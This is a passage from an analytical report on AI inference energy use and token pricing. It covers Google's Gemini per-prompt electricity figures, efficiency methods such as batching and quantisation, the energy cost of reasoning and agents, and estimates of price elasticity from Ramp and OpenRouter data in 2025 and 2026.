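A provider could test this by changing the price of cached input for a random group of customers and comparing their session lengths with those of other customers. Both groups would have to pay by the token, because someone on a flat monthly plan wouldn't notice the change. Accidental cache failures, like the one with Claude Code, offer another test. If people whose cache had stopped working kept running equally long sessions at several times the cost, cheap reuse would have less effect on session length than it seems to.

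## Why energy per request falls while tasks grow heavier

A typical text prompt to Google's Gemini chatbot used 33 times less electricity in May 2025 than a year earlier, according to Elsworth, Huang and colleagues in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). But Google's data centres used about 38 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Text prompts probably account for too little of Google's electricity use for the change in energy per prompt to explain this increase. AI companies have also introduced models that reason at length, work as agents and make videos, all of which use far more electricity per request than a short answer.

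### More answers from each chip

Caching is only one of the ways providers save energy in inference. Another is batching, the practice of serving many users together. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a Microsoft study that later appeared in the journal *Joule*, use a formula that shows how much this matters:

Energy per request = server power × PUE × output tokens ÷ tokens written per second

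A busy server with eight H100 chips draws about 7.1 kilowatts. If the PUE is 1.2 and the server generates 2,300 tokens a second across all its users, a 300-token answer takes about 0.31 Wh. If the same server generated 50 tokens a second for a single user, the answer would take about 7 Wh, even at half the power draw. Providers can't enlarge batches indefinitely, because larger batches make each user wait longer.

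Quantisation stores a trained model's numbers in fewer bits, which frees memory for a bigger batch. Oviedo and colleagues report that going from 16 bits to 8 raises an H100's output by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. Shorter formats save more but can make the answers worse.

Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft the next few tokens. The large model checks them all in one pass, keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, and supplies the next token itself. If the draft has four tokens and the large model accepts each with a probability of 80 percent, one pass produces 3.4 tokens on average instead of one. The large model still does the arithmetic for the tokens it rejects, so the method saves less when big batches already keep the arithmetic units busy. Oviedo and colleagues cite speedups of two to three times.

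A provider can also use a smaller model. Google distils its large Gemini models into smaller ones called Flash and Flash-Lite, which also allow bigger batches. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that distillation cuts energy use by a factor of five to ten.

Routing sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a large one. If 80 percent of requests go to a model that uses a tenth of the energy, average energy per request falls by 72 percent. The saving shrinks if the router misjudges a request and the user has to ask again. But the IEA says competition and users' expectations push companies to offer more capable models than many tasks need.

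Oviedo and colleagues estimate how much improvements already close to wide use could cut the energy of an ordinary request that takes 0.31 Wh. Each on its own, better hardware would reduce this to 0.16 Wh, better serving to 0.11 Wh and better models to 0.08 Wh. Together they could cut it by a factor of 8 to 20. Most of these methods also save chip time, which leaves more room for rebound.

### What Google measured

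Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured electricity use in the data centres that serve the Gemini app. They added up the energy used by all the machines assigned to the app, including those running small supporting models that classify, rank and route prompts, and divided by the number of prompts.

| Part of the system | Wh per median text prompt, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI accelerators at work | 0.14 |
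| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other building overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The total leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's own device. Many earlier studies counted only the accelerators and ran them at high utilisation. Elsworth and colleagues imitated that approach by counting only accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres, and got 0.10 Wh.

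*AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2024 figure at 7.91 Wh and reports that answer quality improved over the same year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to changes in the models and a factor of 1.4 to keeping machines busier. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 32, which accounts for almost the entire fall.

Google's paper lists the company's TPU chips among the likely causes of the improvement but gives no separate factor for hardware. Either newer chips contributed very little that year, or their contribution is included in the factor of 23. A 33-fold gain in one year far exceeds the 30 to 40 percent that chips gain in arithmetic per watt each year.

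The starting point was also unusually high. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that ChatGPT used 2.9 Wh per request, a widely quoted figure that Oviedo and colleagues consider much too high for today's systems. Google's figure for May 2024 was almost three times that. Some of the fall was therefore probably Google catching up with other companies, and it would be unwise to expect another 33-fold fall in the following year.

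### What the median leaves out

Google's energy figure for the "median prompt" is an average for one model, not the median of individual measurements. Elsworth and colleagues calculate the average energy per prompt for each model in the app, rank the models by that average, and report the average for the model that serves the prompt at the halfway point.

This method can produce a sudden drop when users switch models. For example, an app might have a small model that uses 0.2 Wh per prompt and a large one that uses 5 Wh.

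| | Small model serves 40 percent | Small model serves 60 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Median by Google's method | 5 Wh | 0.2 Wh |
| Mean | 3.08 Wh | 2.12 Wh |

The median falls 25-fold, while the electricity for the same number of prompts falls by only 31 percent, even though neither model has become more efficient. Google doesn't publish the mean or the share of prompts each model serves, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 33-fold fall happened this way.

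Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts with very long texts, or on little-used models, use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort the mean. The median is therefore a reasonable guide to how much energy an ordinary prompt uses. For total electricity use, however, the mean is the right number, because the total is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts.

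The gap between the median and the mean can be large even without such a switch. Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 0.31 Wh, but in their model a billion such requests a day use 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh each. Without the 31 percent they add for spare machines, networks and uneven demand, the mean is about 0.56 Wh, 1.8 times the median.

The figure covers only text prompts in one app. Google warns that the figure will change as the company adds models and as people use the chatbot differently.

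### Google's total electricity use

Electricity use at Google's data centres grew by 17 percent in 2023 and 27 percent in 2024, according to Vahdat and colleagues. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) puts the rise in 2025 at 38.4 percent, to 42 TWh. Company-wide electricity demand rose by 37 percent, which Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, calls the largest load growth in Google's history. Growth thus sped up as the energy used by a typical prompt fell sharply.

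Google's data centres used 11.8 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. Gemini text prompts can hardly have caused this increase. At the median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, the extra electricity would be enough for 135 billion more prompts a day, or about 16 for every person on Earth. Even if the mean were several times the median, text prompts would explain only a small part of the increase. The rest must have come from Google's other services and from training its models.

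The comparison can't show that efficiency failed to save electricity either. For every billion prompts a day, the fall from 7.91 to 0.24 Wh per prompt saves 2.8 TWh a year, if people would have sent as many prompts at the higher figure. But Google might never have offered a chatbot that expensive to run free to so many people, in which case the saving was smaller.

A fairer comparison uses two figures for Google's whole business. Vahdat and colleagues report that its data centres did more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity in 2024 as in 2019. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that the company's electricity demand in 2025 was roughly 3.5 times that of 2019, which implies about 2.6 times for 2024. Google's computing must then have grown at least 15-fold in five years. Efficiency gains caused the rise in electricity use only if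 computing would have grown less than 2.6-fold without them. Google's reports don't include an estimate of how much computing it would have bought at 2019 efficiency.

### Why published figures differ

Several figures for the energy used by an ordinary chatbot answer now lie between Google's 0.24 Wh and the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for an average ChatGPT query. Epoch AI estimated 0.30 Wh for GPT-4o, and Oviedo and colleagues estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for open models with more than 200 billion parameters. Oviedo and colleagues combined published speed tests with plausible ranges for server power, PUE and answer length, then calculated the energy use for 10,000 random combinations. Half of the results lie between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

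The agreement among the four figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Altman didn't say what his figure includes, and neither he nor Google said how long the answers were. The figures also describe different models, and two are medians while the others are averages or estimates for a typical case. Still, they make it likely that an ordinary answer in 2025 took a few tenths of a watt-hour.

Bench tests vary much more, even for the same model. The ML.ENERGY benchmark, which simulates a service with many simultaneous users, measured 0.04 Wh per answer for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. AI Energy Score, a project by Hugging Face and Salesforce, measured 1.72 Wh, 43 times as much. Both used 16-bit numbers. The main difference is that AI Energy Score processed one request at a time, which makes models simple to compare but leaves most of the chip's capacity unused.

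| Figure | Wh per answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | 0.24 | production measurement of the whole serving system |
| ChatGPT, Altman | 0.34 | company statement, coverage unknown |
| Large open models, Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 | estimate for busy servers, including the building |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ML.ENERGY | 0.04 | bench test with batching, GPUs only |
| Llama 3.1 70B, AI Energy Score | 1.72 | bench test without batching, GPUs only |
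| ChatGPT, de Vries | 2.9 | 2023 estimate without batching |

Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates that ignore production methods are 4 to 20 times too high. They all work for Microsoft, which has an interest in low figures, but the effect of batching follows from how the chips work, and Google's measurement supports it. Their assumption that servers are nearly always busy could make their figure too low for a service with few users.

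### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens that the user never reads. Oviedo and colleagues compare ordinary answers, with a median of 300 tokens, to long ones, with a median of 5,000. The median energy per answer rises about 13-fold, from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh.

The true increase is probably larger. Oviedo and colleagues' speed data stop at 4,000 output tokens, and they assume that servers generate tokens just as fast beyond that. But longer texts slow decoding and leave room for fewer users in each batch. ML.ENERGY measured 7.45 Wh per response for DeepSeek's R1 on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues convert this to about 21 Wh on an H100, twice their own median for that model.

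A small share of long answers can use most of the electricity. Oviedo and colleagues find that if 10 percent of a billion daily requests are long, total use rises from 0.73 to 1.7 GWh a day, and the long requests account for about 60 percent of it. The median energy per request would barely change, since nine out of ten requests are the same as before.

Oviedo and colleagues also calculate that modest efficiency gains would bring the mixed total back down to 0.8 GWh. This calculation assumes that long requests remain at 10 percent of all requests. If more efficient reasoning led companies to switch it on by default, that share would rise, and at 30 percent the total would again be well above its starting level. They acknowledge this possibility and leave it to future research.

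### Agents and video

The IEA's 2026 comparison covers a wider range of tasks. Its text figures come from a newer AI Energy Score test, and the IEA calculated the two figures for agents by assuming four to six model calls per task.

| Task | GPU energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer, 70-billion-parameter model | 0.05 Wh | bench test |
| Short answer, 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 0.31 Wh | bench test |
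| Agent task without reasoning, 70-billion-parameter model | 1.14 Wh | calculated from bench tests |
| Answer with reasoning, same 70-billion-parameter model | 7.6 Wh | bench test |
| Agent task with reasoning, same model | 50 Wh | calculated from bench tests |

Turning reasoning on raises the energy of an answer about 150-fold here, compared with 13-fold in the Microsoft estimate. Both ratios depend on answer length with and without reasoning, so no single multiplier applies to all reasoning models. The absolute values are also uncertain. The short answer from this 70-billion-parameter model used about 1/34 of the energy that AI Energy Score had measured earlier for Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size.

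These tests count only the energy used by the GPUs, as Ritchie points out in *How much electricity does AI consume?*. In Google's measurement, the whole system used 1.7 times as much energy as the accelerators alone. At that ratio, the 50 Wh task would take about 86 Wh. A production service would probably use less because it serves many users at once, but a long coding session makes far more than six calls.

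Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents gives a better idea of energy use on current hardware. Nvidia's GB300 ran 61,400 agents per megawatt, or about 16 watts of GPU power per agent, compared with about 385 watts on the older H200. Including the rest of the site raises the GB300 figure to roughly 40 watts, so an agent working at the test's pace for an hour would use about 40 Wh, as much as 130 ordinary answers at 0.31 Wh each. This is still a benchmark, in which recorded sessions keep the chips fully occupied, but it measures a whole stream of agent work instead of extrapolating from a single answer.

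Agents also remove a limit on use. A person can read only so many chatbot answers in a day, but an agent can keep running unattended, as the IEA notes.

There is less evidence on images and video than on text. According to the IEA, a high-resolution image may take ten times as much energy as a short text answer, and a video hundreds to thousands of times as much, depending on its length and resolution. If a text answer takes 0.3 Wh, a video that needs a thousand times as much takes 300 Wh, and a service that made 100 million such videos a day would use 11 TWh a year. Neither Google's study nor the Microsoft estimate covers video, so the IEA's range can't be checked against figures from a large commercial service.

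### Ten billion requests a day

The low figures for ordinary answers lead to a puzzle that the IEA sets out. Suppose people send 10 billion requests a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches. The IEA allows 1 Wh for each, three to four times the companies' figures, to leave room for some heavier requests:

10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year

That is less than 1 percent of what data centres used in 2025 and equals an average load of about 0.4 GW. Memory makers can supply enough chips for about 25 GW of new AI servers each year. Companies keep spare capacity for busy hours, but even several times 0.4 GW would be a small fraction of what they are building.

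The same puzzle appears at OpenAI. ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion queries a day in mid-2025. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh per query, they would have needed an average of 35 MW, less than 6 percent of the data centre capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

Most of the planned capacity must therefore serve other purposes, which could include training and experiments. Oviedo and colleagues see training, rapid adoption and the concentration of new sites as a greater strain on power grids than inference. The IEA, however, believes that AI's energy use has already shifted clearly towards inference. If the IEA is right, most of the remaining capacity must serve heavier tasks and AI inside other products, such as search engines and customer service.

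Heavier tasks could account for the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres consumed in 2025. Ten billion daily requests would use that much if they averaged about 42 Wh, which is within the range of estimates for agents. A hundred million agents running around the clock at 40 watts each would need 4 GW, ten times as much as the IEA's 10 billion chats. These calculations show only that agents could use that much. No company that has published a per-prompt energy figure has said how it divides its capacity among chat, agents, video and training.

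### Token, request or finished task

Efficiency can appear to improve or worsen depending on the unit used. Researchers who expect efficiency to restrain demand mostly cite energy per token, or per request of a fixed kind, and both have fallen quickly. Those who expect efficiency to raise demand cite the growing length of requests and companies' total electricity use. In the supply view, the number of installed chips determines power use, so none of these units matters much in the short run.

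Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per request is becoming a weak measure, because one request may now trigger many model calls, searches and checks. He prefers energy per completed task, including retries. The following example uses made-up numbers to compare the two measures. A chatbot answers a programming question in 300 tokens at 0.001 Wh per token and solves the problem 5 percent of the time. A year later, each token uses a tenth of the energy, but an agent makes six calls of 5,000 tokens each and succeeds 80 percent of the time.

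| Unit | Chatbot | Agent a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.001 Wh | 0.0001 Wh | down 90 percent |
| Call to the model | 0.3 Wh | 0.5 Wh | up 67 percent |
| Attempt at the problem | 0.3 Wh | 3 Wh | up tenfold |
| Solved problem | 6 Wh | 3.75 Wh | down 38 percent |

Energy per solved problem is the best measure of what users get for the electricity, but it is a poor guide to total demand. The chatbot's figure of 6 Wh is based on people asking 20 times to get one solution. Most would give up after a try or two and solve the problem themselves, using perhaps 0.6 Wh of AI electricity. In that case, the agent mainly replaces human work, and data centres use five times as much electricity per problem attempted.

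## How strongly AI use responds to lower prices

Even when an efficiency improvement reduces the whole cost of a task, it raises AI's total electricity use only if the price elasticity of demand exceeds one. Published estimates for AI range from 0.55 to 6.8, and the highest come from attributing all the growth in AI use to falling prices. The most careful study finds an elasticity of about 1.1 for individual sellers. Demand across the whole market probably responds less to price, at least in the short run.

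### Two kinds of price

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen sharply. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) puts the fall at more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) grouped models by their score on a combined benchmark and tracked the lowest price in each group. For models about as good as GPT-4, that price fell a thousandfold in two years. This probably overstates what a typical customer could save, because the cheapest model with a given benchmark score may do worse on real work.

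*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates a slower decline. It finds that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020, but that the price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, which is equivalent to falls of 47 and 36 percent a year. The models in each tier also improve over time, so the price declines understate buyers' gains.

The average price customers pay has not tracked the fall in the price of a fixed level of performance. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one connection. Demirer and colleagues found that its average price per million tokens stayed near $1 for input throughout 2025 and moved between about $2 and $4 for output, before discounts for cached input. Average prices didn't fall as much because customers kept moving to better models. Suppose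 a firm pays $3 per million tokens for the best model, and a year later a model of the same quality costs 30 cents. If the firm buys the new best model for $3, it still pays the same price per token, even though the price of the original level of performance has fallen by 90 percent.

Prices for top models have risen. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5, according to Tunguz. The price of Google's flagship Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

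The average price paid for tokens finally dropped in 2026. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks what its American customers pay. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports a 41 percent fall, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September. 资本记事 gives 45 cents for mid-November.

YipitData, a data vendor, lists three causes of falling average prices: more caching, cuts in list prices and greater use of cheap models. Only the cuts in list prices are price cuts in the ordinary sense. Ramp's data show a shift toward cheaper models. The share of tokens from frontier models, the most capable ones, fell from a peak of 53 percent in August to 45 percent in early September. Frontier models accounted for about two thirds of spending in September, so a frontier token cost roughly 2.6 times as much as a non-frontier one. At that ratio, the shift would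 lower the average price by about 7 percent even if no company had changed its prices.

### Where the elasticity of 4.3 comes from

In November 2026 the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated that a 1 percent fall in price leads to 4.3 percent more token use among Ramp's customers and 6.8 percent more on OpenRouter. In Ramp's data, use had risen 11.1-fold while the price had fallen by 43 percent, to 0.57 of its starting level. The 4.3 is the ratio of the two changes in logarithms:

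Elasticity = ln(11.1) ÷ −ln(0.57) = 2.41 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 4.3

But Tunguz also reports that spending rose 4.7-fold. Spending is use multiplied by average price, so the average price must have fallen to 4.7 ÷ 11.1, or 0.42, of its starting level. Using that 58 percent fall lowers the elasticity to 2.8. Tunguz's figures for OpenRouter have the same problem.

EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports a separate analysis by OpenRouter, in which price times use does match spending. Each price in the table is recalculated by dividing spending by use.

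| Data | Use | Spending | Price fall, as published | Price fall, recomputed | Elasticity, if price caused all the growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, Tunguz's main figures | 11.1-fold | 4.7-fold | 43 percent | 58 percent | 2.8 |
| Ramp, January 2025 to November 2026, Tunguz | 84.8-fold | 28.8-fold | 54 percent | 66 percent | 4.1 |
| OpenRouter, Tunguz | 50-fold | 21-fold | about 44 percent, implied by his 6.8 | 58 percent | 4.5 |
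| OpenRouter, January to mid-November 2026, EconoTimes | 44-fold | 7.6-fold | 83 percent | 83 percent | 2.2 |

The mismatches may come from combining different periods or samples. The two accounts of OpenRouter also give spending figures that differ by a factor of almost three. Tunguz used a third-party tracker, while OpenRouter counted only paid tokens, so the two may not cover the same use.

Even with the arithmetic corrected, the formula has a bigger problem because it attributes all growth to price. AI use also grows because models improve, new firms sign up and companies launch products such as coding agents. Isolating the effect of price requires first dividing total growth by the growth that would have happened at the old price. The table does this for Ramp's 11.1-fold rise, using the recomputed price.

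| Growth in use if the price had stayed the same | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| none | 2.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.5 |
| 4.7-fold | 1.0 |
| 8-fold | 0.4 |
| 11.1-fold | 0 |

Spending grew 4.7-fold, so Ramp's data point to an elasticity above one only if use would have grown by less than that without the price fall. Nobody has measured how much use would have grown if prices had not fallen, but there are good reasons to think the growth would have been large.

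Token spending by businesses rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown*. Prices on OpenRouter were roughly steady in 2025. If Ramp's customers paid similar prices, lower prices can explain little of that rise.

"Tokenmaxxing" means using as many tokens as possible, and some employers encouraged it in early 2026. SemiAnalysis describes a ranking at Meta that showed employees consuming over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. By comparison, OpenRouter served a little over 100 trillion tokens from January to early December 2025. Some Meta employees had agents do research for hours just to climb the ranking. Ramp notes that Uber spent its whole 2026 AI budget in four months. This growth came from managers' enthusiasm, and much of it might have happened even if tokens had been more expensive.

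The average price can also fall because people use AI differently. Suppose a firm buys a million tokens of ordinary input for $1. It then adopts an agent that rereads its history before each step, and this rereading adds nine million cached tokens at 10 cents per million. Use rises tenfold, spending rises to $1.90 and the average price falls by 81 percent. Tunguz's formula gives an elasticity of 1.4, although neither token price has changed.

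The estimated elasticity also depends heavily on which price is used. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, writes that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago and that prices have fallen almost as fast, which implies an elasticity only slightly above one. If the average price that Google's customers paid had merely halved, the same growth in use would imply an elasticity of 8.4.

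Some of the growth that came from better models may still be a consequence of efficiency, which is part of the reason companies can sell a better model at last year's price. Analysts measuring the full effect of efficiency on electricity use should therefore probably count some of that growth, though it is unclear how much. Those measuring only how customers respond to price should remove all of it.

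### Comparing sellers of the same model

Demirer and colleagues controlled for changes in quality by comparing companies that sell the same model. Anyone with enough chips can run a model whose weights are public, and more than 20 companies sell some of these models through OpenRouter. Their prices differ, sometimes by a lot.

The study used 32,539 daily observations from 2025, each covering one model from one seller. It estimated how much token use changes with price, after accounting for the seller's speed, its delay before the first token and the longest text it accepts. The estimate depends heavily on which other factors are held constant.

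| Comparison | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All models on the same day | 0.55 |
| Sellers of the same model | 1.08 |
| Sellers of the same model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between sellers | 1.11 |

The first figure is too low because good models are both expensive and popular, which hides how much high prices reduce demand. Demirer and colleagues prefer the third figure. Its standard error of 0.22 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below one.

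The elasticity for the whole market should be lower, because a seller that cuts its price takes customers from its rivals. Suppose two companies each sell 100 tokens a day of the same model. One lowers its price by 10 percent and sells 11 more tokens, an elasticity of 1.1. If 8 of those sales came from the other company, total use rises by only 1.5 percent while the average price falls by about 5 percent, so the market's elasticity is 0.3.

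OpenRouter's software adds to this problem because it often picks the seller for the customer, partly on price. Some of the measured response is therefore the software choosing a cheaper seller. Demirer and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run.

Day-to-day price changes can't show how AI use responds in the long run, because a firm may need months to decide on a new use for AI and build it. The OpenRouter data also cover only open models, and OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the market for running language models.

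Other studies of OpenRouter's data also find a modest response. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, by whoisnnamdi, estimates an elasticity of almost exactly one and finds that price explains only 18 percent of the variation in a given model's use. *State of AI* (2026), based on 100 trillion tokens, finds that demand is inelastic overall, but that people used some very cheap, fast models for many more tasks. Nagle and Yue report that closed models accounted for 80 percent of tokens in an average month, even though they cost about six times as much as open ones. Because these studies use much the same data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate markets would be.

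There is also limited evidence from model releases that cheap models may create new uses, while more capable ones replace older models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released the same month, was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, and total use on OpenRouter grew as its use grew. But Demirer and colleagues could compare only the weeks before and after each release, so something else could have caused the growth.

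### What happens when a company cuts its prices

OpenAI's discounts in the summer of 2026 came close to an experiment on how AI use responds to price. On 9 July the company released three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-range version; and Luna, the cheapest. Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by about 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Sol stayed at full price, so it is a useful comparison.

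The changes in use below come from OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. The spending figures and elasticities are calculated from those changes, and the elasticities account for the small rise in Sol's use.

| Model | Full discount | Daily token use | Spending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 90 percent | up 13.8-fold | up about 40 percent | 1.1 |
| Terra | 60 percent | up 5.6-fold | up about 2.2-fold | 1.8 |
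| Sol | none | up 1.1-fold | up 1.1-fold | |

Both elasticities exceed one, but they describe two products with many close substitutes. Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7 to 7.8 percent. Even if all the extra tokens were new use, total use on the platform was only about 8 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

OpenRouter says about three quarters of the gain in share came from other companies' models. That doesn't measure how many tokens customers moved, because shares add up to 100 percent and rivals would have lost share even if their customers had stayed. Use of models from outside OpenAI rose slightly during the discount, though use of Anthropic's fell. Some of the extra use was probably new, but these figures don't show how much.

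The half-price offer ended on 14 August, which doubled the price of both models on OpenRouter, but over the next six days their use averaged 38 percent more than during the offer. Price alone can't easily explain this increase. About a third of the customers who had tried the models kept using them, and a few of those were evidently very large. The offer may have introduced firms to models that they then built into their products. A price cut can therefore have a lasting effect that an elasticity measured over a few days would miss.

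Price cuts also don't always come from efficiency. OpenAI says engineering work cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20 percent and raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent. If those are separate gains, together they lower the cost by about 30 percent, much less than Luna's 80 percent price cut. OpenAI may have found other savings, but Axios mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models. When a company lowers a price by accepting less profit, people use more tokens and each token takes as much electricity as before.

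资本记事 reports that, according to Anthropic's securities filing for its planned share sale, price cuts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million. Sellers rarely publish such figures. This one is weak evidence of low elasticity, because such estimates usually multiply the price cut by the amount sold, which leaves out any sales that the lower price attracted. The sum is also small relative to Anthropic's growth. Tunguz reports from the same filing that revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, an increase of about $15 billion. If the $600 million covers the same six months, it is about 4 percent of that increase.

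Tunguz draws the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's Opus 4.5, that elasticity is well above one. The model came out in November 2025 at a price 67 percent below that of earlier Opus models, according to YipitData, and Anthropic's quarterly sales growth then jumped from 48 to 132 percent. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and tokenmaxxing began soon after its release. The lower price probably helped, but the sales figures don't show how much of the growth it caused.

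### Spending stalls while use grows

Businesses' spending on tokens almost stopped growing in late summer 2026. According to Ramp data reported by 资本记事, it grew 42 percent in July, 1.5 percent in August and September together, and 1.65 percent in October. One of Ramp's two chief executives said the Jevons paradox had broken down.

Token use kept rising quickly. Kharazian (2026) writes in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that Ramp's average price per million tokens fell 21 percent in a month. If spending rose by 1.65 percent over the same month, use must have grown by about 29 percent. EconoTimes reports a similar pattern on OpenRouter, where use rose 39 percent between two four-week periods while spending did not rise.

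Flat spending means that use grew just fast enough to offset the fall in price, which is an elasticity of one by Tunguz's method. OpenRouter's own measure of elasticity was 5.5 for the second quarter but only 1.2 for the fourth, according to EconoTimes. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling "ever closer to zero". But at zero, lower prices would not have increased use, and spending on OpenRouter would have dropped by more than a quarter unless something else had raised use. OpenRouter's measure could also have fallen without customers becoming less sensitive to price, if tokenmaxxing and new products had inflated the second-quarter figure and then faded.

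Kharazian offers several reasons for the stall. Many engineers take holidays in August. Some companies have made cheaper models the default for their staff, because these now do most jobs well enough. Spending is also concentrated, with 1 percent of businesses providing 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. In August the median firm in that top group cut its monthly spending per employee by 9.7 percent, to $7,205, though by October the figure had reached about $10,200. Ramp warns that its estimate for this group is volatile and that late transactions can change it. A change in these few firms' budgets can easily outweigh everyone else's response to price.

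Firms also seem to respond very differently to lower prices. According to 中财网's *AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报* (2026), OpenRouter found that large companies tend to keep the savings, while growing companies whose products depend on AI tend to increase their use. The average elasticity could therefore change because one group grows faster than the other.

People's time limits how much more AI a firm can use. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, finds that businesses' token use holds steady through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, much like their other card spending. Agents working around the clock without supervision would produce a flatter pattern. If an employee has to direct each agent and check its work, cheaper tokens reduce only part of the cost of using AI, so a cut in token prices should increase use only a little.

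Some newer uses look more like a delayed response to lower prices, which would not show up in a comparison of daily changes in price and use. Customer service and support departments' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October, though engineering teams still accounted for 72 percent. Falling prices may have made AI worthwhile for customer service, where many messages are simple and a cheap model is often good enough. Companies might also have adopted it because better customer service products came out that summer.

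The stall may already have ended. 资本记事 reports that, by mid-November, Ramp's measure of token spending was growing by 12 percent per period and use by 27 percent. By Tunguz's method, that suggests an elasticity of about 1.9, up from 1.1 in October. This estimate is a poor basis for a forecast because it changes so much within weeks.

The Ramp and OpenRouter data also omit much of the market. Tunguz notes that corporate card data exclude large contracts signed directly with AI companies and purchases through cloud marketplaces, where Anthropic earns nearly half its revenue. OpenRouter's figures exclude free models, subscriptions and customers who use their own account with an AI company. Lower token prices affect chatbot users on free or flat monthly plans only if the provider raises its limits or offers a better model.

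### From tokens to electricity

An elasticity for token use can't be applied directly to electricity use, because energy per token depends on the kind of token and the size of the model. The table shows how a tenfold rise in tokens could affect electricity use, assuming that a cached token takes a fifth as much energy as an uncached one and that a small model uses a tenth as much energy per token as a large one.

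| How token use grows tenfold | Electricity |
|---|---|
| The same kind of tokens on the same large model | up tenfold |
| All the extra tokens are cached input | up 2.8-fold |
| All use moves to the small model | unchanged |

Much of the recent growth probably resembles the second and third rows, since agents reuse most of their input and firms have moved work to cheaper models. In those cases, token counts grow faster than electricity use. Reasoning has the opposite effect because it adds output tokens, which take the most energy.

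Spending may be a better guide to electricity use than token counts. Demirer and colleagues observe that the prices of different kinds of token broadly follow the resources each uses. Reading from the cache is cheapest, followed by ordinary input and then output, which typically costs three times as much as input. If energy per token fell exactly as fast as the average price, total electricity use would rise and fall with spending, so it would stay flat if spending did, even with 39 percent more tokens.

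But prices also include profit, which varies widely. Closed models cost about ten times as much as open ones with similar benchmark scores, but they probably do not use ten times as much electricity. A firm that switches from a closed model to an open one of the same size could cut its spending by 90 percent while using almost as much electricity as before. A discount like the one on Luna does not change the energy used per token. The extra Luna tokens added their full electricity use to demand if they were new use, but they may have reduced demand if they replaced tokens from a larger model.

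The estimated growth in electricity use depends heavily on how much energy per token is assumed to have fallen. On OpenRouter, paid use rose 44-fold between January and mid-November 2026. If energy per token fell by 83 percent, as the average price did, the electricity behind that use rose 7.6-fold. If energy per token only halved, electricity use rose 22-fold. Some of either increase came from customers who had previously bought their tokens elsewhere, and their switch to OpenRouter added nothing to AI's total electricity use.

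## What forecasts assume about efficiency

Forecasters project data centres' electricity use in two main ways. They can estimate how many servers companies will install and multiply by the power each one draws, or they can project how much AI people will use and divide by the work done per unit of electricity.

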